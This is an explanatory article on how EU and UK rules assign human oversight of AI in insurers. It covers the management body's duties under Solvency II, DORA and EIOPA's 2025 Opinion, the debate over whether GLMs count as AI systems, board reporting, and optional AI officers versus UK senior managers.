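# Human oversight of AI in insurance: the management body, AI officers and proportionality

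## How an insurer is governed and what human oversight of AI means

Insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to set prices, decide whom to cover (underwriting), settle claims and look for fraud. About 85% of the insurers that the Central Bank of Ireland surveyed use AI to some degree, according to *Central Bank Publishes First Insurance Newsletter Of 2026*, an article on the legal-news site Mondaq. Human oversight of AI means the arrangements by which people inside the firm keep control of these systems and answer for the results. In the European Union, these arrangements rest mostly on insurance governance rules that predate current AI, and partly on the AI Act of 2024, the EU's general law on AI. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU body that coordinates national insurance supervisors, explained how it reads the older rules in its *Opinion on AI Governance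 and Risk Management* (2025).

### The management body and the control functions

Company law in Europe follows two models. In a one-board system, as in Ireland, the executives who run the company sit on the same board as the non-executive directors who oversee them. In a two-board system, as in Germany, a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board monitors it. EU insurance law uses the term "administrative, management or supervisory body" (AMSB), or more plainly "management body", to cover both models.

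In countries where insurers have two boards, national law decides whether the management body is the management board, the supervisory board or both. If national law doesn't specify, it is the management board. This rule comes from the detailed regulation that supplements Solvency II, the EU directive on insurers' capital, governance and reporting, and the wording appears in EIOPA's *Definitions*, a page of its online rulebook. An EU text about what the management body must know about AI may therefore apply only to executives in one country, but also to the board that supervises them in another.

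Article 40 of Solvency II, set out in EIOPA's *Responsibility of the administrative, management or supervisory body*, gives the management body, whoever its members are, "ultimate responsibility" for the insurer's compliance with the rules adopted under the directive. The article makes no exception for work the insurer hands to software or to a supplier. EIOPA applies the same idea to AI, so an insurer may outsource some oversight tasks but not the responsibility, and it is as responsible for a system it buys as for one its own staff built.

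Solvency II requires four key functions below the management body. A function here is a capacity to carry out certain tasks and need not be a department.

- Risk management identifies, measures and monitors the risks that the insurer runs, and reports on them.
- Compliance advises the management body on the law and checks that the firm obeys it.
- Internal audit, which must be independent of the activities it examines, tests whether the firm's controls work.
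- The actuarial function coordinates the calculation of technical provisions (the money an insurer holds against future claims) and gives an opinion on the underwriting policy.

The data protection officer is not part of this group. The role comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and involves advising on and monitoring the handling of personal data.

In its Opinion, EIOPA gives most of these people a role in overseeing AI. Compliance and audit check that the firm's use of AI is lawful, the data protection officer checks how personal data is processed, and the actuarial function controls the AI systems within its own tasks. EIOPA lists no role for risk management, although much of the Opinion is about managing the risks of AI.

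### Three levels of oversight

People use "oversight" for activities that have little in common. An insurer might use a system that reads motor claims and proposes to pay or refuse each one.

Human oversight can mean having a human in the loop, who reviews individual outputs before they take effect. For example, when the system proposes refusing a claim, no letter goes out until a claims handler has opened the file and either agreed or changed the outcome.

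A person may instead monitor the system as a whole and step in when something goes wrong, which is called having a human on the loop. For example, the software settles small claims without waiting for anyone, while a claims manager follows refusal rates, complaints and a sample of closed files. If refusals in one region suddenly double, the manager suspends automatic settlement and has the files examined again.

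The management body governs all AI use in the firm. Its members decide whether software may refuse a claim, which claims must always reach a handler, and who reports on the system's errors and how often. They consider the claims system alongside the pricing and fraud systems, and do not need to review individual claim files.

Claims handlers, managers and the management body cannot replace one another in overseeing AI. A handler who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice a small bias spread over thousands of them, and a manager looking at refusal rates cannot tell that a particular claim should have been paid. The management body depends on both for its information.

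Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends on both the software and how the insurer uses it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish recommendations, which humans evaluate, from decisions, which take effect without human intervention. A recommendation that the firm applies automatically becomes a decision. If a handler accepts every proposal unread, the firm is therefore in effect making automated decisions. A Polish newspaper article on insurance pricing, Dziennik.pl's *AI wyliczy składkę za polisę. Nie każdy algorytm ubezpieczyciela jest wysokiego ryzyka*, similarly says that the employee has to understand the model's limits and have the authority to depart from its recommendation.

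Some disagreements about oversight are about the level at which it should take place. *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) reports that Europe's actuaries want the actuarial function's sign-off under Solvency II to count as "meaningful human oversight" under the AI Act. An actuary who signs off a pricing model has examined the model, but the sign-off does not mean that anyone has checked an individual applicant's price. Whether that is enough depends on the level at which the law is meant to secure oversight. EIOPA's treatment of human oversight deals mainly with roles, escalation procedures and training, and does not choose between a human in the loop and a human on the loop.

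### Which EU law governs what

Five EU laws bear on the subject. Three belong to insurance or finance, and the GDPR and the AI Act apply to every sector.

| Law | What it governs | Where it touches AI in an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency II (2009) | Capital, governance and reporting of insurers | System of governance, internal control, quality of the data behind technical provisions |
| Insurance Distribution Directive (2016) | Design and sale of insurance, by insurers and by intermediaries such as brokers | Fair treatment of customers, clear product information, approval and review of products |
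| GDPR (2016) | Personal data | Data protection officer, limits on fully automated decisions about people |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act, DORA (2022) | Information technology in financial firms | Technology risk management, security, continuity and fall-back plans |
| AI Act (2024) | AI systems, according to their risk | Strict duties for pricing and risk assessment in life and health cover, few duties elsewhere |

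The GDPR has the oldest rule on keeping a human in the loop. Its Article 22 gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. If an insurer relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, the customer can still ask for a human to intervene.

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, prohibiting some practices and placing the strictest duties for permitted uses on high-risk systems. In insurance, these are systems used for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home pricing systems are not high-risk, and claims handling systems generally are not either. Dziennik.pl reports that the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's enquiry point, treats claims handling as a separate stage from pricing. For systems that are not high-risk, the Act adds little beyond some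 transparency duties, such as telling customers that they are dealing with AI, and the promotion of AI literacy among staff. Insurance laws continue to apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

The AI Act and insurance law may subject insurers to overlapping supervision. Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, has warned that in some countries one authority may check insurers against the AI Act and another against insurance law, according to Actuarial Post's *Call for greater clarity on EIOPAs opinion on AI*. EIOPA raised the risk of inconsistent supervision in a letter to the EU institutions in April 2026, which Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* summarises.

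### The legal status of the EIOPA Opinion

EIOPA published the Opinion on 6 August 2025 under Article 29(1)(a) of its founding regulation, which gives it the task of building a common supervisory culture. The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors and concerns insurers and intermediaries, but it binds neither group. It is weaker than EIOPA's formal guidelines because supervisors must declare whether they will comply with guidelines, but don't have to do so for opinions.

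The Opinion covers only AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the AI Act. EIOPA (2025) said in its announcement that it limited the scope to avoid regulatory complexity. Somewhat oddly, the Opinion therefore covers a health insurer's claims software but not its pricing model, which may matter more to customers than anything else the firm runs. The management body is still responsible for the pricing model because, as EIOPA points out, Solvency II applies to all AI systems in insurance.

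EIOPA also maintains that the Opinion creates no new requirements and only interprets existing law for AI systems that were rare or unknown when legislators wrote it. This is correct as a matter of legal form but less clear in substance. EIOPA writes that members of the management body "need to have sufficient knowledge" of how their firm uses AI and of the potential risks, and it derives this from general provisions on governance and internal control that do not mention AI. An insurer can argue that those provisions do not reach so far, but it would be arguing with its own supervisor. Supervisors have begun to use the Opinion, and Mondaq reports that the Central Bank of Ireland reminded firms of its principles in March 2026. EIOPA will examine supervisors' practices two years after publication, which gives supervisors a further reason to take the Opinion seriously.

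### What counts as an AI system

All of this requires distinguishing AI systems from other software. EIOPA's Opinion adopts the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, which the European Commission divides into seven elements. An AI system (1) runs on machines, (2) has some degree of autonomy and (3) may continue to adapt once in use. It (4) pursues stated or implied objectives and (5) infers from the data it receives how to produce (6) outputs such as forecasts, text, recommendations or decisions, which (7) can affect physical or digital environments. Inference is the main element that distinguishes AI, since much ordinary software has most of the other elements.

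For insurers the hard case is regression. A generalised linear model (GLM), the standard tool of insurance pricing for decades, is a formula that gives each characteristic of a customer a weight and combines the results into an expected number or cost of claims. Linear and logistic regression are simple cases of it, and a generalised additive model (GAM) extends it by allowing smooth curves in place of straight lines. The German Association of Actuaries, DAV (2026), gives an example for motor insurance, with invented numbers:

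log(expected claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × annual mileage + 0.180 × regional class + 0.140 × type class

Anyone can read the effect of each characteristic from the formula. One more year of age lowers the expected number of claims by about 2.5%, and one step up in regional class raises it by about 20%. DAV also fitted a neural network to the same data. Over some age ranges, its predictions rose and fell irregularly, and no single number in the network gave the effect of any one characteristic.

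The boundary matters because only an AI system can be a high-risk AI system, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make clear. Whether the high-risk duties will apply to a life insurer's pricing GLM from 2 December 2027 therefore depends on whether the GLM meets the definition of an AI system.

DAV argues that GLMs and GAMs fail the definition on three elements. It says that they have no autonomy because experts specify the equation, and that they are not adaptive because they do not change between updates. It also says that they do not infer as the Act requires, because the equation fixes the range of possible outputs in advance. The Commission's 2025 guidelines seem to weaken this argument. The Commission treats adaptiveness as optional because the definition uses the word "may", and it finds some autonomy in any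 system whose output no human has exactly specified. It also counts the building phase as part of inference, including supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples how inputs relate to outputs. An actuary chooses the variables in a GLM, but in practice the weights come from past claims.

DAV has better support in the exceptions. The same guidelines list linear and logistic regression among methods that do not go beyond "basic data processing", and treat long, established use as a sign of this. They also exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match, though the examples are forecasts based on, for instance, last week's average temperature, and a motor tariff is much more complex. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the regression exception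 concerns only regression as an aid to mathematical optimisation, that logistic regression used for decisions about people remains within the Act, and that the age of a method should be irrelevant. ICCL was commenting on the February 2025 version, but the sentences it criticised remain in the July version.

ICCL seems to have the stronger case on the wording. DAV's best argument is about policy, because insurers lose a reason to prefer a transparent formula if it carries the same duties as an opaque network. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the wording means. Without waiting for a ruling, EIOPA asked the EU institutions in April 2026 to add to the Act an exclusion for GLMs and GAMs under human supervision, according to a statement of support from the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2026). The request suggests that EIOPA did not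 think the existing text was safe to rely on. EIOPA sent a further letter to the Commission in July (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026).

EIOPA and DAV want similar relief for these models, but their proposals would have different effects. EIOPA would remove the models from the high-risk class, and any that still met the definition of an AI system would then fall within the scope of the Opinion. DAV would exclude them from the definition, and so from the Opinion as well. Insurers would still have to govern them because, as EIOPA notes, insurance law requires adequate controls on mathematical models whether or not they are AI. Neither proposal settles how to treat a GLM that forms one part of a larger, partly automated system. AAE (2025) had asked EIOPA for guidance on this case during the consultation on the Opinion.

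### The questions in dispute

Three questions remain contested. The first is what the management body must know and do. EIOPA makes the body's members responsible for all AI use and expects them to have "sufficient knowledge", while Insurance Europe holds that existing rules already provide the necessary mechanisms. The second is whether a firm needs to appoint a person for AI. EIOPA leaves an AI officer optional and the actuaries stress the functions that insurers already have, whereas the United Kingdom makes named senior managers answerable for their areas of the business. The third is how much less small insurers may do. The revised Solvency II directive will lighten governance duties for small and non-complex firms from January 2027, as an earlier edition of Mondaq's *Insurance Quarterly Legal And Regulatory Update* explains. EIOPA ties AI measures chiefly to the effect of each system,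 and AAE (2025) wants them to reflect both that effect and the firm's size and complexity.

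## The case for making the management body responsible for all AI use

There are legal and practical arguments for making the management body responsible for all of an insurer's AI, as EIOPA does. The legal argument starts from the general duties of the people who run an insurer. The practical argument is that some decisions about AI don't clearly belong to anyone else in the firm.

### What the law already asks of the management body

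Article 40 of Solvency II gives the management body "ultimate" responsibility for compliance with the directive, which leaves room for other people to be responsible too. A claims manager, for example, answers to her superiors for the claims system. But if that system refuses valid claims for six months, the members of the body cannot escape responsibility by showing that they had delegated the system to her. The supervisor also does not have to work out which department failed before taking the matter up with them.

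Article 40 of Solvency II does not cover the duty to treat customers honestly and fairly, which comes from a different law, the Insurance Distribution Directive. Article 41 largely closes this gap by requiring a system of governance that provides for sound and prudent management of the business. An insurer that lets a pricing model run unchecked may break the distribution rules through the prices it charges. It may also break Article 41 through its lack of control, and the management body is responsible for that breach under Article 40.

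Article 42 requires the people who run an insurer to be "proper", meaning honest and of good repute, and "fit", meaning that their qualifications, knowledge and experience are adequate for sound and prudent management. The regulation that supplements the directive lets an insurer spread expertise across the management body, so not every member needs to be an actuary or a lawyer. As a firm moves its pricing and claims decisions into AI systems, managing it soundly and prudently comes to require some knowledge of those systems.

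Article 5 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the most explicit of these provisions. It requires the management body to define, approve, oversee and take responsibility for the firm's arrangements for managing information and communication technology risks. The body sets the firm's tolerance for these risks and approves the policy on technology suppliers. It must also set up channels for reporting to it on supplier arrangements, important changes to them and major incidents. Members must keep their knowledge up to date, including through regular training. Since AI systems are software, Article 5 covers their security and their failures, but it does not cover every harm they can do. For example, a pricing model can unlawfully overcharge a group of customers even when it is secure and running without outages.

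EIOPA lists DORA Article 5 in the legal basis of its Opinion, but from Solvency II it lists only Articles 41, 46 and 82, on governance, internal control and data quality. Leaving out Articles 40 and 42 makes its case look weaker than it is. Article 42 would have been a more direct basis than a rule about internal controls for the knowledge that EIOPA expects of members of the management body.

The practical argument is that someone must be able to see and change how an insurer's AI systems work together. Suppose a fraud system scores claims, the claims system delays every claim with a high score, and the pricing system later treats a delayed claim as a sign of risk. All three department heads could truthfully report that their systems perform well, while some honest customers wait longer for their money and then pay more for their cover. Someone with authority over all three departments has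 to notice the connection and may have to order a change that makes one department's results worse.

Board members would also have less reason to learn about AI if they could delegate responsibility for it to a head of data, because the less they knew, the safer they would be. Ignorance does not protect them if they cannot delegate the duty. However, when ten people share a duty, each may assume that a colleague has read the papers, and nobody performs it. To the extent that EIOPA addresses this risk, it does so by naming specific things that the members must do.

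### The four duties in the Opinion

Paragraph 3.30 of the Opinion makes members of the management body responsible for the overall use of AI, calls for them to have sufficient knowledge of it, and gives them the tasks of defining the firm's AI policy and communicating it internally.

"Overall use" means the whole set of systems and the controls around them. Members of the management body have to answer for whether the firm could have prevented a wrong price or caught it in time, not for each wrong price as though they had set it themselves. That depends on escalation, the route by which a claims handler can raise a doubt with someone who has the power to stop the system. EIOPA wants policy documents to define escalation procedures along with people's roles. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found in October 2026 that some firms had deployed AI before they had a clear escalation route,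 according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*.

EIOPA asks members of the management body to know how the firm uses AI and what the potential risks are. Neither requires them to understand the mathematics. A member with no technical background may have this knowledge if she knows which claims the system can refuse on its own, how often customers get its refusals overturned, and what the firm would do if it had to switch the system off at short notice. Being able to explain how a neural network learns isn't enough if a member doesn't know that the firm uses one to refuse claims.

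It is unclear how much is "sufficient". EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics, in *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), similarly asked management boards for "sufficient understanding" and did not define it either. The group was more precise about the head of the actuarial function, who need not be an expert in AI but must understand the techniques in use well enough to challenge them and make informed decisions. A similar standard would suit a board, applied more to the firm's main uses of AI than to its techniques. It is also unclear whether every member must meet the standard. EIOPA's wording refers to the members, which suggests each of them, whereas fitness under Solvency II depends partly on the members' collective knowledge. A workable reading is that all members should know the main uses and their risks, and at least one or two should know enough to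 recognise a poor explanation from management.

EIOPA expects the insurer to document its approach to AI across the organisation, including the controls that apply throughout a system's life. The insurer can write a separate AI policy or extend its existing frameworks for risk, models and products. It should review the approach regularly, particularly when the number, type or importance of its systems changes. A policy that only commits the firm to "responsible AI" meets none of these expectations, because it leaves the choices to whoever builds the next system. A useful policy has to specify, for example, which decisions software may never make alone and how high an error rate the firm will accept.

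Supervisors can test whether a firm has communicated its AI policy. They can ask claims handlers what the firm's rules on AI are and compare the answers with what the board approved.

### Systems bought from suppliers

Many insurers buy AI systems from software firms, and a supplier usually knows far more about its product than the insurer's board does. The insurer still remains responsible under both paragraph 3.11 of the Opinion and Solvency II's rules on outsourcing. This is because the customer did not choose the supplier and has no contract with it, and the insurance supervisor generally has no direct authority over it. Also, if buying a system shifted responsibility to the supplier, insurers would have a reason to buy the systems they least wanted to answer for.

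EIOPA expects insurers to obtain adequate information and assurances about what a system they buy can do, its limitations, and the data the supplier used to train and test it. Suppliers sometimes refuse, saying the information is their intellectual property. The insurer should then reduce the resulting risk in other ways, for example through contract terms, an external audit, or its own testing and monitoring. An insurer buying a fraud-detection product could run several thousand old claims with known outcomes through it and count how many honest customers it flags. The board would then know something about how the product affects customers, even without knowing how it works.

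Insurance Europe argued in its *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) that insurers should not be expected to keep records of training and testing data for systems they buy. It said that insurers often cannot see the data or the code, and that taking reasonable steps to obtain relevant information from the supplier should be enough. This is a fair point about records, since insurers cannot keep information they never received. The final Opinion does not expressly exempt bought systems, but the substitutes in paragraph 3.11 have much the same effect. Neither position helps an insurer that can get no information and has no good way to test the product. Its management body then has to decide whether to use a system it cannot examine, and should be ready to reject it.

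### How a board can carry out the duties

The Opinion is brief on method. Much of the practical detail comes from the 2021 report by EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics, a stakeholder group whose views are not necessarily EIOPA's. The group wanted the management board to receive regular updates on AI, especially on significant uses. It also wanted the board-approved risk management framework to cover AI, with internal audit testing it. It suggested that the board approve the most material uses before launch.

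An illustrative table in the report assigns roles according to an AI system's impact. The management board approves a high-impact system during development, along with the head of IT, the developers, the AI or data officer and the compliance function. The data protection officer, risk management and the actuarial function are consulted. Internal audit only receives information, which helps it stay independent of a system it will later examine. The board only receives information about medium-impact and low-impact systems.

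This saves the board's time, but oversight then depends heavily on who decides that a system is low-impact. In the group's example, only the developers approve a low-impact system. A team that wants a quick launch has a reason to rate its own system low, and the board would then read about the system in a list instead of deciding on it. The board can guard against this by approving the rating criteria and having someone outside the development team check a sample of the ratings. EIOPA supplies usable criteria, including the number of customers affected, how far the system acts on its own, the sensitivity of the data, and whether the insurance is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. For effects on the insurer itself, EIOPA considers business continuity, the firm's finances and legal duties, and its reputation.

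### What a quarterly AI report would contain

Neither EIOPA nor its expert group prescribes a form or a frequency for reports to the board. Quarterly reporting fits many boards' meeting schedules and is frequent enough to catch model drift, the slow decline in accuracy that occurs when conditions change but the model is not updated. Insurers should report serious incidents to the board without waiting for the next quarterly report.

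The table below sketches a report for a medium-sized motor and home insurer. It draws on the records and metrics in EIOPA's Opinion and the management information listed in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The triggers in the last column are illustrative, since neither body sets any.

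| Part of the report | What the board reads | Finding that should trigger a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | Each system's purpose, impact rating and supplier, with changes since last quarter | A high-impact system is running without approval, or a system's rating has risen |
| New uses | Purpose, test results, known limits, and why a simpler model would not do | Every proposed high-impact use |
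| Performance | Error rates against the limits set at launch, and signs of drift | A system exceeds its limit, or management asks to relax the limit |
| Customers | Refusals, complaints, overturned decisions, and error rates by customer group | An unexplained difference between groups |
| Suppliers | Contract changes, missing information, and systems that depend on the same supplier | A critical system has no fall-back, or a supplier withholds assurances |
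| Incidents and audit | Failures, near misses, audit findings and overdue repairs | A serious incident, or any audit finding |
| Benefits | Time saved, use by staff, and customer satisfaction | A high-impact system brings risk without the expected benefit |

Solvency II sets a low threshold for audit findings. Internal audit must report its findings and recommendations to the management body, which must decide what action to take on each. The management body should set the limits for the other items when it approves a system, because limits chosen after the results are known tend to be ones the results already meet.

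Averages are a particular danger in reports of this kind. Suppose that the insurer's claims system may wrongly refuse at most 3% of valid claims. Handlers reopen a random sample that contains 1,080 valid claims and find that the system wrongly refused 27 of them, or 2.5%, so the system appears to be within its limit. Broken down by age, the same sample looks different:

| Customers | Valid claims in sample | Wrongly refused | Rate |
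|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 65 and over | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| All | 1,080 | 27 | 2.5% |

Older customers with valid claims are two and a half times as likely to receive a wrong refusal. This comparison of error rates corresponds to what the Opinion's annex calls "equalized opportunities". The sample includes only 180 older customers, so their true rate of wrong refusals could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 9%, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this wide. A board reading these figures should send older customers' refusals to a handler straight away, even before it knows which variable caused the difference, and ask for a larger sample and an explanation.

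Fairness figures also need interpretation. EIOPA warns that some group fairness measures can conflict with actuarial fairness, the principle that customers with the same risk pay the same price. If young drivers have more accidents, a motor insurer that charges by risk will charge them more on average, and a measure based only on equal outcomes will show a disparity. The board therefore has to choose which kind of fairness the firm should measure in pricing, a policy decision it should not leave to the data team.

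Another weakness is that the people who run the systems supply much of the report. The board needs at least one source independent of them, which is another reason for internal audit to test the figures as well as the models.

### How other standard-setters divide the work

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global standards for insurance supervision, published its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* in July 2025. An application paper explains how existing standards apply and adds no new ones. Under the principles behind this paper, the board sets the insurer's objectives and strategy and oversees senior management, which runs the business from day to day. The insurer must also keep the same oversight of material activities it outsources as of those it performs itself. EIOPA describes its expectations as aligned with the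 IAIS's work, and they clearly are on outsourcing. But the principles separate oversight from management more sharply than EIOPA does on the question of who writes and announces policy.

New York divides responsibility in a similar way. Its Department of Financial Services, in *Insurance Circular Letter No. 7* (2024), makes the board responsible for the overall direction and oversight of AI, and senior management for daily implementation. Insurers remain responsible for tools obtained from vendors. The letter covers only underwriting and pricing, whereas EIOPA's Opinion also covers claims systems. Unlike the Opinion, however, the letter does not exclude life and health pricing.

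The FSB's practices, which are not binding, apply to every kind of financial institution and go into more detail. In the consultation version of June 2026, the board and senior management align AI with the firm's business model, strategy and risk appetite (the amount and kinds of risk it is willing to take). They may prohibit some uses, such as the FSB's example of fully automated decision-making in critical business areas. They also provide the money and skills that the firm's plans require, including skills on the board itself. The FSB reports that some large financial groups have trained directors and senior managers in master classes developed with universities and consultants. Others have concentrated on basic AI literacy and clear limits on which tools staff may use. The FSB also wants boards to review earlier decisions not to use AI, which EIOPA's list of board duties does not include.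 For example, an insurer that turned down a fraud-detection system two years ago may now be losing money as a result.

The FSB seldom separates "the board and senior management", explaining in a footnote that the division of work between them differs from country to country. A legal commentary on Mondaq bases its advice to adopt a "board-approved AI strategy" on the FSB's passage on strategy. The advice is sensible but more specific than the FSB's wording. The FSB (2026) said at an event in July that the practices were a reference primarily for boards and senior management and were not meant to become an international standard.

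The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. The board's role seems to have changed little, since the passage PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes from the final version matches the consultation almost word for word. The main changes concern AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with limited supervision. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval. The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the intensity of oversight should depend on each use's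 importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

These triggers are a natural part of the AI policy that an insurer's board sets. The policy might allow an agent to request documents and pay small, undisputed claims, but require a handler's approval before the agent refuses a claim or accuses anyone of fraud. Staff can work out the technical details, but how much authority to give the agent is a question of risk appetite.

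### Insurance Europe's objection

Insurance Europe accepts that human oversight is important but thinks that executive managers should define and communicate the AI policy, a task EIOPA gives to the management body. It argues that the management body generally has an oversight function and will not be the one to explain the policy to staff. It also wants the body's involvement to be proportionate. More broadly, it complains that EIOPA's frequent use of "should" turns interpretation into obligation. It wants EIOPA to delete any point that Solvency II or the distribution directive does not explicitly contain, or mark it as a suggestion.

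The strength of the objection depends on national company law. Where the management body is the management board, the default in two-board systems, EIOPA's duty falls on the same executives Insurance Europe would choose. Where national law includes the supervisory board in the management body, the objection is much stronger, because a body meant to monitor the executives would be writing the policy it later monitors. EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics avoided this problem by assigning the policy to the management board. It expected the supervisory board to play a more passive role, typically being informed about the firm's use of AI, for instance in the annual report.

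In a one-board system, whether the board should define the AI policy depends on what "define" means. Insurance Europe is right that a full board is a poor place to draft a policy, but the law already expects the management body to make the main choices and approve the text. Solvency II requires the body's prior approval for the insurer's written policies on risk management and internal control, where the rules on AI will often belong. DORA goes further and uses the word "define" for the body's role in managing technology risk. Insurance Europe's position that executives should define the policy instead is hard to reconcile with DORA, at least for the technological side of AI.

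Its point about communication is better, because no provision in the Opinion's legal basis expressly requires the management body to announce an AI policy to staff, and a chief executive can do so on the body's behalf without weakening its control. EIOPA could have met the objection by asking the body to approve the policy and make sure that staff know it. Instead, its final text of August 2025 kept the duty, and members remain responsible for "defining and internally communicating the vision and policy". A supervisor who reads this sensibly will accept a policy that executives draft and present, provided the minutes show that the board discussed and made the main choices.

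Insurance Europe got most of what it wanted on proportionality. Paragraph 3.30 opens by referring to a risk-based and proportionate approach, and EIOPA applies the principle to every governance measure in the Opinion. The management body may therefore spend an afternoon on a system that refuses claims and only a line of its report on one that sorts the post. But it is equally responsible for both, because Article 40 does not set a lower level of responsibility for minor systems. If the post-sorting system loses complaints for a year, the management body must answer for that too.

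## The case for one named person responsible for AI

An insurer's management body meets a few times a year, while the firm's AI systems run every day, so it depends on other people to tell it what the systems are doing. One proposal is to give this job to a single named person. Some supporters want an AI officer, who advises and coordinates across the firm. Others want an accountable executive, a senior manager who answers to the supervisor for an area of the business that may include AI. People often confuse the two roles, partly because either person might have the title "head of AI".

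### An adviser and an executive

An insurer appoints an AI officer as it would any other employee, without needing the supervisor's approval. The officer keeps track of the AI systems in use, advises the departments that build or buy them, and warns management when something looks wrong. She can order a department to stop using a system only if the insurer has given her that power. If oversight fails, she may lose her job, but the insurer and its management body remain responsible to the supervisor for the systems.

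The insurer also chooses its accountable executives, but in the United Kingdom, where the model is well established, a regulator generally has to approve them before they start. An accountable executive runs part of the business and can spend money on a system, change how staff use it or switch it off. If the firm breaks the rules in her area, the regulator can ask what she did to prevent it and may penalise her personally. Both roles differ from that of the people whom the AI Act requires firms to assign to a particular high-risk system.

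Suppose a claims system starts refusing valid claims in March and nobody stops it until September. An AI officer should have noticed the rise in refusals, asked the claims department to explain it, and taken the matter higher if the explanation was poor. The executive who runs claims should have suspended automatic refusals. If the officer warned the executive and the executive ignored the warning, the executive is fairly clearly at fault. If one person held both posts, she was checking her own decisions, and the firm may have had no warning.

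### The AI officer in EIOPA's two texts

The fullest account of the AI officer comes from the 2021 report of EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics. The group thought there "may be value" in appointing an AI officer or someone similar, such as a data officer, depending on the complexity, scale, potential impact and intended use of the firm's AI. It set no threshold. An insurer that uses AI only to sort its post would hardly need an officer, but the case is much stronger when departments separately use AI to set prices, refuse claims and look for fraud.

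The officer is meant to keep the work of the business and technology teams consistent. The group wanted her to have enough expertise to oversee and advise every function. It also suggested that she could coordinate the certification of AI activities, which presumably means formally confirming that they meet the firm's requirements. The insurer may create a new position or add the tasks to an existing one. The group's examples of existing roles are the actuarial function, the data protection officer and the head of IT.

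The group saw several advantages in making one named person responsible for AI. She can focus on making sure every team knows which policies apply to it, whereas a claims manager's main job is settling claims. She can also monitor and coordinate all the firm's uses of AI, and staff know where to go for expertise. Monitoring all the uses together is probably the most valuable of these, because no single department is likely to notice a problem that arises between systems.

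The group warns that a firm may create parallel responsibilities if it appoints a person without fully embedding her in its existing governance. For example, risk management and compliance may already assess a new pricing model. If the AI officer also assesses it, using her own form and rating scale, the same model may be rated medium-risk in one register and high-risk in another. Each assessor may also be less careful because the others are checking too. To avoid this, the insurer has to write down what the officer decides, whom she reports to and whose assessment prevails when assessors disagree.

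In the group's text the officer oversees and advises, but in its table of roles she also approves systems, which makes her position unclear. She, the head of IT and the developers decide on medium-impact systems, which the board does not approve. If one of these systems goes wrong, she will be reviewing her own judgement. An insurer that follows the table should have someone else check these systems after launch.

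Four years later, EIOPA devoted only part of a sentence to the officer. Under paragraph 3.31 of the Opinion, insurers "could also decide to appoint an AI officer" to provide oversight and advice to all functions. The same sentence lists other options, including an AI or data committee and a dialogue with social partners, such as unions, about the implications of AI. EIOPA left out the group's test for when the post is worthwhile, its examples of roles to combine and its warning about parallel responsibilities.

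The word "could" makes the post optional, and the rest of the Opinion supports that reading. EIOPA generally uses "should" for what it expects of insurers, and the roles it lists in paragraph 3.30 do not include an AI officer. Paragraph 3.31 is about arrangements that fit the insurer's business model, which leaves the choice to the insurer. EIOPA also says that the Opinion sets no new requirements, and none of the laws in its legal basis mentions an AI officer, so a compulsory post would be hard to reconcile with that statement.

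A supervisor applying the Opinion therefore has no grounds to treat the absence of an AI officer as a failing in itself, but it can still ask who does the work an officer would do. Paragraph 3.10 calls for staff roles, and how they interact, to be clearly defined, so an insurer without an officer should be able to say who would notice if two of its systems were interacting badly. If a large insurer can't give a good answer, appointing an officer may be the simplest fix.

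### Senior managers in UK insurers

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to insurers since December 2018, assigns responsibility to individuals. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together. The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for it falls to the people who already run the areas that use AI or control its risks.

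In a motor and home insurer, the division might look like this, although firms allocate responsibilities differently:

| Senior manager | Part of AI the role would cover |
|---|---|
| Chief operations officer | The technology: purchasing, security, changes and fall-back plans |
| Chief risk officer | Whether the firm identifies and controls the risks of its systems |
| Chief underwriting officer | Use of AI in deciding whom to cover and on what terms |
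| Chief actuary | AI in actuarial work, such as estimating future claims |
| Executive responsible for claims | Automatic payment and refusal of claims |
| Heads of compliance and internal audit | Compliance with conduct rules, and independent testing of controls |
| Chief executive | The firm's overall strategy, and problems that cross departments |

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects widespread use of AI could fall within the duties of many senior managers. It thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to colleagues in charge of IT and risk. On this view, a chief underwriting officer whose department relies on an AI model would probably not avoid responsibility by saying the model was a matter for the technology team.

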